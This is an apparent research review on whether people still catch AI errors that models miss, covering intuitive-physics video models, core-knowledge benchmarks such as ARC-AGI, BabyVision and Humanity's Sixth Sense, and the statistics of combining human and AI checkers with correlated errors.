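Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors. An organisation plants errors by slipping known mistakes into the work, then records how many the overseer catches. This gives a direct estimate of the hit rate, and a run of misses can trigger a break. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which gives the overseer a reason to keep flagging them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on the measure. The planted errors also need to resemble the real ones, because an overseer who notices every time a cup vanishes may still miss a cup that turns into a different one.

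## Can models acquire this knowledge from data?

Models can learn some of infants' expectations about objects from ordinary video. The evidence is good for object permanence but much weaker for solidity, the expectation that solid objects, such as a robot's hand and a tape dispenser, won't pass through each other. No one has shown whether more video is enough for models to learn the rest, or whether they also need built-in knowledge or a body.

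The answer affects how long people will keep their advantage. If ordinary training supplies the missing priors, the advantage will shrink as developers train models on more and better video. It may last longer if models need built-in representations of objects, or experience of moving around and handling things. Even then, developers could supply what is missing, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did when they wrote preferences and efficiency into their program.

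Whether infants are born with core knowledge is a separate question from whether models can learn it from data. A model might learn from video what infants know from birth, or fail to learn something that infants learn within weeks.

### How V-JEPA learns

The main evidence for learning comes from Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They studied V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of videos:

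1. The training program hides part of a clip, usually the same large block in every frame.
2. An *encoder* turns the visible part into a *representation*, a set of numbers that summarises its content.
3. A *predictor* uses this to estimate the representation of the hidden part.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the target.
5. The program adjusts the encoder and predictor to bring the estimate closer to the target.

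The second copy follows the encoder slowly. After each step, its new weights are α times its old weights plus (1 − α) times the encoder's weights, with α just below 1. This keeps the target fairly steady while the encoder changes.

V-JEPA trains on unlabeled videos, without any definition of an object. Because it predicts a summary instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

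Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA by having it predict how video clips would continue and using its prediction error as a measure of surprise, as in the later tests of V-JEPA 2. The model had been trained only to fill in gaps in videos, not specifically to predict the future.

### What it learned

Garrido and colleagues tested models on three collections of matched clips, on which guessing scores 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on the simple computer animations of the original IntPhys, 66% on the simulated scenes of GRASP, and 62% on the filmed scenes of InfLevel. Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models scored little better than networks with random weights.

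The random networks are a control, because a quirk of the clips can sometimes reveal the answer. On GRASP's support clips, for example, they averaged 58%, while five trained V-JEPA models averaged 98%, so the trained models had clearly learned something. The trained models also beat the random networks on permanence in all three collections. But they showed no significant gain on collisions in GRASP, or on solidity in either GRASP or InfLevel, although infants react to solidity violations at two and a half months.

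Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions and similar interactions may be too rare in the training videos. V-JEPA also processes only three or four seconds at a time, so it has difficulty using earlier events that determine what can happen later.

One version of the model learned from only 128 hours of tutorial videos and still scored over 70% on every principle that Garrido and colleagues considered in this comparison. However, training repeated that footage about 2,000 times, for the equivalent of 30 years of video. The result shows that a small range of experience can be enough, but not that the model learns as quickly as an infant.

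Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge doesn't have to be hardwired for a system to understand intuitive physics. That is a fair conclusion for object permanence, since V-JEPA has no built-in concept of an object, but their results leave the question open for solidity.

### What the high scores measure

Other video models also do very well on the original IntPhys, but much worse on the other two collections. The table shows results from *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025).

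| Model | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMOS-4B, a video generator | 99.5% | 60.1% | 44.8% |
| V-JEPA, largest version | 89.4% | 73.0% | 59.9% |
| DINO-world | 91.3% | 76.0% | 63.7% |
| DINO-Foresight | 87.8% | 64.9% | 62.8% |

Garrido and colleagues attributed V-JEPA's success mainly to its predicting abstract summaries, because a model that predicted pixels had done badly. COSMOS complicates this explanation because it predicts compressed pictures, yet is nearly perfect on IntPhys. But it scores below chance on InfLevel, so its IntPhys score can't reflect a general grasp of physics.

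DINO-Foresight learned to predict video from city driving footage alone, though it builds on an image network with much broader training. It still scored 88% on IntPhys, a set of animations of simple objects. When Baldassarre and colleagues trained DINO-world on the same driving footage, it scored only 67%. Success on IntPhys therefore takes some learning, but perhaps not much about how objects behave. Baldassarre and colleagues treat all three collections as a "sanity check rather than a benchmark".

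The scores also depend on the test settings. For each model and each principle, Garrido and colleagues used the context length that gave the best score. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting for all of GRASP, and the original V-JEPA scored 50.7%, no better than guessing. The choice of settings may therefore largely explain why it scored 66% earlier.

A high score might also come from detecting unusual movement. An object that jumps across the screen breaks a law of physics, but such movement is also rare in ordinary video. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) separated these explanations in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* by flipping and reversing clips. A clip of a falling ball is still physically possible when mirrored, but when turned upside down it shows the ball falling upwards. Neither change affects the basic statistics of movement.

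On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and reversed clips but not for mirrored ones, as expected if the model has learned about gravity and inertia. It failed the same check on IntPhys, where it had scored 98%, because its surprise rose only for the mirrored clips. Hu and colleagues presented this early-stage work as a conference poster, but it fits Hristov and colleagues' falling-sphere experiment, where V-JEPA 2's error depended on whether the sphere stopped or fell, regardless of which outcome was possible.

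### Would a child's experience help?

What infants see is very different from internet video, so perhaps models need to learn from what children see. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of head-camera video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. They tested it on IntPhys 2, the harder successor to IntPhys.

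The model scored 50%. A different kind of model trained on the same footage scored 53%, the version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough. However, all four models scored close to chance, so the test could hardly have shown whether models learn more from one kind of video than another.

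The child-video model also had very little training. Xu and Cai examined the version that Su and colleagues released and estimated that it had processed only about 260 hours of clips, less than one pass through the footage. A large public version of V-JEPA had processed about 600 times as many clips.

Xu and Cai's own model had more training, on an 868-hour collection called BabyView. By the end, it scored in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys and about 50% on Physical Concepts, another collection of matched clips. In the pairs it got right, its surprise where a violation occurred grew stronger during training, but its accuracy barely improved. This is better evidence against head-camera video than the IntPhys 2 result, because other models do well on the original IntPhys. But the large V-JEPA had processed about 100 times as many clips, so the BabyView model may have needed more training.

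Su and colleagues suspect that children learn physics partly by relating their own movements to what they see. A head camera records the view but not the child's decision to turn or reach. If this is right, models that learn only from video will lack important information, and robots could be a better source of training data than the internet.

Before infants can handle objects with any skill, they react when one solid object seems to pass through another, so practice with objects can't be the whole source of their expectation that objects are solid. Moving their eyes and head could still matter.

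Two related studies report modest results. *Time-JEPA* added recordings of physical measurements over time to the training data and scored 57.8% on GRASP, compared with 55.6% for a version that received only extra video. Hristov and colleagues tested three models that predict what will happen after a given action. Giving these models the wrong action raised their prediction error, so they use information about actions. But so did recolouring the scene, which left the physics unchanged. Neither study tests whether a model needs a body to acquire this knowledge.

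### Does size help?

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue that larger vision-language models do not reliably acquire the most basic abilities. Their test, CoreCognition, presented at ICML in 2025, has 1,503 multiple-choice questions about images and videos. The questions cover 12 abilities, which they ordered by Piaget's stages of cognitive development. In one question, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to locate the ball.

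Li and colleagues tested 230 models. The table compares two of them with 20 people recruited online, starting with the abilities that the researchers place earliest in development.

| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary: where one object ends and another begins | 86% | 87% | 79% |
| Continuity | 79% | 63% | 64% |
| Permanence | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Spatiality: basic geometry of space | 76% | 68% | 61% |
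| Perceptual constancy: looks change, properties don't | 91% | 81% | 88% |
| Intuitive physics | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Perspective-taking: what others see | 92% | 43% | 55% |
| Conservation | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| Hierarchical relations: what belongs to what category | 72% | 58% | 75% |
| Intentionality: what others want | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88% | 78% | 85% |
| Tool use | 92% | 97% | 98% |

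Both models did far worse than people on permanence and perspective-taking, but better than people on intentionality and tool use. As models grew larger, seven of the nine earlier abilities improved significantly less than the three latest ones, and perspective-taking got worse. Step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference to 10 of the 12 abilities.

The link with child development is less clear than the table suggests. Li and colleagues put intentionality in the last stage, but infants of about seven months seem to encode which toy a person is reaching for. Moving intentionality to the early group would weaken the claim that models are worst at what children learn first. A better summary is that models did well on questions about what people want and what tools do, and badly on those that required tracking objects or viewpoints.

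The table of individual results may also contain an error. Seven of the 30 models listed have the opposite profile on two abilities. QVQ-72B, for example, scores 83% on perspective-taking and 31% on intentionality. Li and colleagues write in the text that reasoning models like this one did worse at perspective-taking, so the two columns may be swapped for these models.

Li and colleagues used *concept hacking* to test whether correct answers reflected understanding. They made matched controls for 45 items by changing the pictures and keeping the questions. Suppose a photo shows a straight bridge that seems to narrow in the distance, and the question is whether it really gets narrower. A model may answer "no" because that is the usual answer to such puzzles. In an altered picture the bridge does get narrower, so a model that relies on the usual answer gets it wrong.

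Li and colleagues classified a model as using a shortcut if it answered only the original version correctly. If it got the original wrong, they classified it as lacking the ability, regardless of its answer to the altered version.

Most models scored above chance on both versions. People did about equally well on the two, but almost no model did. GPT-4o was among the models that relied heavily on shortcuts. How susceptible a model was to the altered items had no simple relation to its size. With only 45 pairs, each model's result is rough, but the results show that a good score on the ordinary questions can overstate what a model understands.

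All the models in CoreCognition date from early 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for the leading models of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026), covers only perspective-taking, in 103 models with 1 to 90 billion parameters. In the Director Task from August 2026, seven of nine newer models still ignored the other person's view, but Gemini 3.0 Pro never did. So at least one model has overcome a weakness that size alone seemed to make worse, although its developer may have changed much more than its size.

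### Knowledge that a model does not use

A model that answers wrongly may still have learned something relevant. When Li and colleagues put a short description of the concept before each question, accuracy rose by more than six points, more than with any other prompt. They think the description helps the model retrieve knowledge it already has, but it could instead encourage a standard answer, as a definition of conservation did in Luo and colleagues' tests. Most CoreCognition items have no altered version, so we can't tell from the gain which explanation is right.

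Probes give more direct evidence, but the result depends on the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, a simple probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 41% on IntPhys 2, while one that could compare different moments in a clip scored 78%. The second probe's score fell by 61 points when it was given only a single frame, so it was using changes over time. The percentages all correspond to fractions of 51, which suggests a very small test set and a margin of error of about 13 points. A more powerful probe can also learn some of the physics from the labelled examples. The result therefore shows that V-JEPA 2 retains useful information about events, but not that it already separates possible events from impossible ones.

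Some of that information may fade before it can affect the model's predictions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that the surprise test on the original IntPhys works best with representations from V-JEPA 2's middle layers. The final layers serve the prediction task more directly and may lose information about which movement belongs to which object. If so, engineers could improve a checker by reading from a different layer, without training on any new video.

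GEOPHYS, whose image networks learned only from still pictures, takes this approach further. To measure how sharply a clip's path bends, it treats its summary of each frame as a point, z. If v₁ = z₂ − z₁ is the first step and v₂ = z₃ − z₂ is the second, the turning angle θ satisfies

cos θ = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

Two steps in the same direction give an angle of 0°, and a sideways step gives 90°. GEOPHYS also uses related measures, such as how much step length varies.

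LikePhys contains 650 matched pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, including scenes with cloth, liquids and shadows. Each network picked the impossible clip about 78% to 81% of the time. Taking the most confident network's answer for each pair raised this to 98.3%, even higher than on IntPhys 2. Internò and colleagues also tested twelve video generators on LikePhys by comparing how probable each generator rated the two clips, and the generators scored only 39% to 56%.

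The image networks register irregular change, which often accompanies a physical violation but isn't the same thing. These results therefore don't show that the networks understand physics, and Internò and colleagues don't claim that they do. One network usually picked the wrong clip in pairs with a running tap, getting only 19% right, and another got 38% right on falling balls.

Such a signal can still be useful for oversight. Internò and colleagues had the video generator MAGI-1 produce 16 continuations of each real clip and used GEOPHYS to choose one. This raised MAGI-1's score on Physics-IQ, the test with the dominoes and the rubber duck, from 50.0 to 64.5. Always choosing the best of the 16 would have given 72.9. The generator itself had learned nothing new, but a person checking the selected videos would probably have had fewer physical errors to catch.

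## How fast is the gap closing?

On most tests of common sense with up-to-date scores, models have caught up with people within about two years of the first results, and sometimes within months. The main exception is Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS), where the best model is still almost 40 points behind. The table compares the first scores of leading models with the latest ones.

| Test | Task | People | First frontier score | Latest score |
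|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | Trick questions in text about space, time and social situations | 83.7% | 41.7% (o1-preview, 2024) | 86.6% (Claude Fable 5.1, late 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles on coloured grids | 53% to 60% on average | 3% (o3, April 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| BabyVision | Picture puzzles of the kind children solve | 94.1% | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026) | 82.0%, or 91.3% when it could run code (Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026) |
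| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | People can solve every game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 79% on the standard setup (Claude Fable 5.2) and 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra), both November 2026 |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Drawing floor plans from photographs | 0.586 | 0.362 (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 0.586 (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | Inferences from photographs and silent video | 93.1% | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) | 55.4% (Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026) |

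The table leaves out IntPhys 2 and ConservationBench because nobody seems to have published scores on them for the leading models of late 2026. Developers also tend to report the tests on which their new models do well, so the table may make progress look more even than it is.

### Puzzles that need only core knowledge

The ARC-AGI tests are closely related to the infant research because their designers try to make puzzles that require only core knowledge. A puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few coloured grids, each before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This might require treating a patch of touching squares as one object, counting objects or reflecting a shape, but it doesn't require language or facts learned at school.

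OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025. Almost nineteen months later, GPT-6.2 was at 95.8% on *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests. The leaderboard's human score of 100% only means that at least two people solved each puzzle. The average person scored about 60% by one count and 53% by another, so the best models overtook the average person well before they approached 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the human score of 98% on the first ARC-AGI test, by contrast, came from one person who attempted all 100 tasks.

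ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses simple games. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The best model at launch scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, the software also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard one, depending on the setting. Since the same model could solve nearly all the games, most of its failures on the standard setup were probably failures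 of memory. Newer models also do better on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%.

The score also depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Using the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that people would stay ahead on this measure. (It had originally compared models with the second-best person on each level, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck affected that baseline too much. The earliest and latest scores may therefore not be strictly comparable.)

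The games have fixed rules and goals, and take place on a grid. Astra tracked them in a code-like shorthand that recorded each object's position and behavior. That is harder with a photograph of a bookshelf, where the model first has to work out where everything is. Astra missed nearly half of the questions in HSS, so being able to reason about objects on a grid evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can read a real scene.

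### Picture puzzles for children

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested vision more directly. Its 388 questions, of 22 types, are based on children's textbooks and standard vision tests. A model might have to follow a line through a tangle, count the blocks in a stack or find the piece that fits a hole.

Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children from one school, 20 per age group. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds.

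The averages hid large differences between types of question. Gemini 3 Pro got 83% right on one kind of line-following task and 20.5% on counting blocks, while the adults got 100% on both. In another task, tangled lines connected three pieces of rubbish to three bins. The model switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the plastic cup and the apple core.

By August, the best score had risen to 82.0%. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reproduces the release notes in which Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, reported this result for Qwen3.8-Max. (The notes' figures for an older model, Qwen3.7-Plus, match those on Qwen's own page for a smaller model.) They also show how much the scores depend on whether a model can write and run code while it works:

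| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0% | 91.3% |

Code probably helps because a program can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes precisely or trace a line by its colour. Claude Opus 4.8 evidently understood most of the puzzles, but couldn't see well enough to solve them without code. A person would probably add much less to the model's check once it can run code, as with image tools on HSS.

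A model that scores 91.3% could still do much worse than people on particular types of question. It got about 34 answers wrong, and since the average type has about 18 questions, it could have failed two whole types, such as counting blocks and following lines, and solved everything else. The total score doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated like this or spread across many types.

### Floor plans and trick questions

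In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent looks at about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and draws its floor plan. Half of the score depends on which rooms the plan connects. If A is the set of real connections and B is the set in the plan, this part of the score is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of connections in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose an apartment has five connections, and the plan gets four of them right and adds one that doesn't exist. J is then 4/6, or 0.67. The rest of the score covers features such as the number of rooms and doors. Andon Labs rescales the total so that a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

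People and Gemini 4 Carbon both scored 0.586. The tie is limited evidence, because people drew only 12 of the 50 apartments, while the agents drew all 50 and kept notes from one to the next. A mirror image of the correct plan also gets full marks, so the test can't show whether models still have the trouble with mirror images that Tan and colleagues found in their mental rotation task.

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice text questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reports that the human score of 83.7% comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and SimpleBench later listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. By mid-2026, SimpleBench listed Claude Fable at 81.9%, and Tabbit reports 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Because the human sample is so small, Claude Fable 5.1's three-point lead over the human score is best treated as a tie. But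 models have clearly closed most of the original 42-point gap, as their strong results on written false-belief tests would suggest.

### Do gains on one test carry over to another?

A model that sees better in general should improve on other visual tests too, but one that improves because its developer trained it on similar puzzles may not. Such training is quite easy to arrange, and Chen, Xie and colleagues collected 1,400 extra examples for their own training experiments.

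The BabyVision gains seem to have carried over only weakly. Four models have scores on both BabyVision and HSS:

| Model | BabyVision, without code | HSS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 23.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0% | 33.0% |

Qwen3.8-Max scored almost twice as high as Claude Fable 5 on BabyVision but about the same on HSS. This may be partly because the tests measure different things. Guo and colleagues describe BabyVision as a test of what a picture explicitly shows, and HSS, their own benchmark, as a test of what it implies. However, they attribute over half of the failures on HSS to misperception, so much better perception should have given Qwen3.8-Max a higher score there.

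Another comparison supports this. Qwen reports that its 27-billion-parameter model improved from 28.9% to 65.7% on BabyVision's puzzles between versions 3.6 and 3.8. The same update raised its score on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes for robots, only from 62.5% to 65.5%, so whatever raised the puzzle score had little effect on ERQA.

Scores on HSS have been rising too, though unevenly:

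- *GPT Sol*: 30.0% (version 5.6), 31.2% (6), 46.6% (6.1)
- *Claude Opus*: 23.5% (4.8), 30.5% (5), 44.6% (5.5)
- *Gemini Flash*: 32.6% (3.5), 31.9% (3.6), 39.8% (3.7), 41.6% (3.8)

Each score has a margin of error of three to four points, so small changes mean little. Large changes are more informative because all of these models came out before Guo and colleagues published their test in October, so their developers could hardly have trained them on its questions. Scores rose by 11 to 17 points in all four domains between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, even though the newer model used about 30% less reasoning per task. This looks like a broad improvement in interpreting scenes.

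Models that score higher on HSS also tend to score higher on floor plans. Across the seventeen models with published scores on both tests, the correlation is about 0.9. For example, between versions 5 and 5.5, Claude Opus rose from 0.304 to 0.512 on floor plans and from 30.5% to 44.6% on HSS. The correlation doesn't prove that both tests depend on one skill, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything. But the gains on each test probably didn't come only from practice on that test.

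Models now score too high on ARC-AGI-2 for it to measure such changes. Claude Opus rose only from 90.4% to 93.3% between the same two versions. Scores near a test's ceiling can therefore make progress seem to have stopped while models are still improving quickly elsewhere.

### Two readings of the trend

These results may mean that each gap closes within a year or two of being measured. The gap closed in about two years on SimpleBench, at most a year and a half on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on Blueprint-Bench 2. If HSS follows the same pattern, models will match people on it by 2028 at the latest.

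Each new test also reveals a gap that earlier tests missed. Models scored near the maximum on the original IntPhys and then little better than chance on IntPhys 2. They scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, although they were already doing well on its predecessors. The gap between humans and models when a test is released hasn't been shrinking either. It was 42 points on SimpleBench in 2024, 39 on IntPhys 2 in 2025, and then 44 on BabyVision and 40 on HSS in 2026.

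But those initial gaps are weak evidence, because researchers usually design new tests around things that models do badly. A test on which models already matched people would attract little attention. The gaps could therefore stay at about 40 points even if such weaknesses were becoming rarer and harder to find. The first reading has a similar problem, since publishing a test gives developers a target. A gap may close on the published questions and stay open in the work they were supposed to represent.

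Existing gaps can close while new ones appear. If gaps simply close, an organisation should expect its human checkers to become redundant in one area after another. If new gaps keep appearing, it should expect to keep its checkers but move them to different errors. The HSS scores somewhat favour the view that gaps simply close, because the gap on HSS was already narrowing before anyone had measured it. However, the BabyVision results are a warning that a high score can reflect a narrow skill.

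Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the readings:

- *Fresh questions of an old kind.* Once models match people on a test, researchers could write new questions of the same types and keep them private. If models did as well on these, the gap would really have closed.
- *Older models on new tests.* Guo and colleagues tested several generations at once, which showed how fast scores had been rising before the test existed. If other new tests showed the same pattern, new gaps would be less worrying, because they would already be closing when researchers found them.
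- *Random samples of real work.* Researchers could draw a fresh sample of AI output every few months, without regard to what models find hard, and record how often people catch errors that models miss. A share that fell towards zero would support the first reading. A steady share made up of changing types of error would support the second.

### Why a trend line can't give a date

One way to estimate when models will reach the human level is to extrapolate their scores. Andon Labs does this for floor plans and finds that the best score rises by about 0.04 a month. At that rate, a model would reach a perfect score of 1 by about September 2027. But the highest possible score can't be inferred from this trend. If the photographs don't show every door, no model could reach 1, however well it understood space.

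Straight-line forecasts also fail when progress comes in jumps. The best ARC-AGI-3 score in March 2026 was 0.5%, and GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on 9 July. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about 2030. But Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% fifteen days after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup in early September.

The choice of which scores to compare can affect the estimate even more. GPT Sol gained 1.2 points on HSS between version 5.6 in July and version 6 at the start of September. At that pace, it would take almost eight years to reach the human score of 93.1%. It then gained 15.4 points by the end of September, a pace that would close the remaining gap in under three months. Neither estimate is reliable, although both use real scores from the same family of models.

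The main problem is that none of these scores measures a human overseer's advantage over models at catching errors, and better curves would not solve it. A model that matches people's average on a set of puzzles may not match them on generated video or robot logs, and the errors change as the systems that make them improve. *Physion-Eval* measured something close to this advantage, but only once, with models from around the start of 2026. Repeating that study with newer checkers and newly generated clips would give a second data point for tracking the advantage over time.

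## When does a human check still add something to an AI check?

A human check adds something when people catch errors the AI check misses and those catches outweigh the false alarms that come with them. In recent studies, people and models often missed different cases, but most ways of combining their judgements lost much of this advantage.

### How a weaker checker can help

Suppose an AI checker misses a share m₁ of all errors and a person misses a share m₂. If the organisation holds back every output that either of them flags, the only errors to get through are the ones both miss:

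P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, negative if the two tend to miss different errors, and positive if they tend to miss the same ones (*correlated errors*).

Take 100 errors, of which the AI misses 10 and the person misses 40. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the errors get through, so the much weaker checker has caught six of the AI's ten misses. The square root comes to about 0.147, so at a correlation of about 0.41 both miss 10 errors and the person adds nothing. (With these miss rates the correlation can't go any higher, because the two can't share more than the AI's ten misses.)

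The person can also miss many errors overall and still catch most of the ones the AI misses. Suppose eight of the AI's ten misses are of a kind that people catch 90% of the time, such as objects passing through each other, and the other two are of a kind that people catch 40% of the time. On average, the person misses 0.8 of the first kind and 1.2 of the second, so two errors in total get past both checks. The person may still miss 40 of the 100 errors, but the AI catches nearly all of those.

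A person who catches these errors will also raise some false alarms. If there are also 900 sound outputs and the person wrongly flags 5% of them, someone has to resolve 45 extra cases.

| How the misses overlap | Correlation | Errors that get through | Extra errors the person catches | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person misses everything the AI misses | 0.41 | 10 | 0 | No extra catches |
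| Independent misses | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| The person is strong where the AI is weak | −0.14 | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |

If only 100 of 10,000 outputs were flawed, the same person would raise 495 false alarms, or about 60 for each of the eight extra catches.

An organisation willing to resolve 45 more false alarms could instead set the AI to flag more readily, until it raises that many more itself. If the AI then caught the same eight errors on its own, the person would add nothing. A fair test therefore compares the human-AI pair with an AI working alone at the same false alarm rate.

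### Do AI checkers miss the same errors?

A second AI model could do this job instead of a person, unless it shares the first model's blind spots.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

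AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, judging written answers without a reference solution, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges favored similar models even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

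Those models are now old, and multiple-choice questions are some way from real checking. A follow-up with newer models had similar results, though. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers on 400 items from RewardBench, a test for AI judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open models were right only 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. A rough formula converts *n* correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

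n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three strong judges, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Using models from different companies hardly helped, because their strong models were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other.

Part of the correlation may come from mistakes in the test, because a wrong reference answer marks every judge who answered correctly as wrong. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and each judge is right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. The judges would then appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors barely changed the correlation among the open models, but those models made so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels would have little effect.

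AI judges that tend to make the same mistakes can still be the best available. On RewardBench, a majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six strong and five weaker models. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

With more than two checkers, pairwise correlations can also understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Neither voting among the models nor choosing between them could have solved those 17. An organisation with several AI checkers should therefore count the errors that all of them miss, rather than infer the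 number from correlations.

### Do people miss different ones?

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items came from tasks that included spotting deceptive messages, checking facts and deciding whether a household robot should refuse a task. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The committees alone were right on 12.7% of the items, and Sonnet alone on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78%.

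The correlation between people's errors and a model's was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Flash's. A correlation of 0.41 made the person useless in the earlier example, but here people and the model each miss over a third of the items, so they have more chances to make different mistakes. The formula predicts that both will be wrong on about 22% of the items (0.13 + 0.41 × 0.23), which matches the observed rate.

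People were less accurate overall than either Sonnet or Gemini. They were still more useful than Gemini as a check on Sonnet, because they corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

The clearest case for common sense was the household robot. On tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People were also more cautious than they needed to be, and refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted. (Some of the reference answers are debatable. One of them requires the robot to refuse to slice a potato "without guidance".)

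Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which a model scored 70% or more in screening, so people would probably have fewer errors to correct in ordinary work. Both models were also much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026.

A human check can also add something when photographs are submitted as evidence in disputes. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 untrained people and four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. Four independent checkers with the same average hit rate would all have missed only about 10%. On 18.8% of all the images, most people were right and most of the models were wrong. The reverse was true of 10.4%, and both groups were wrong on 15.2%.

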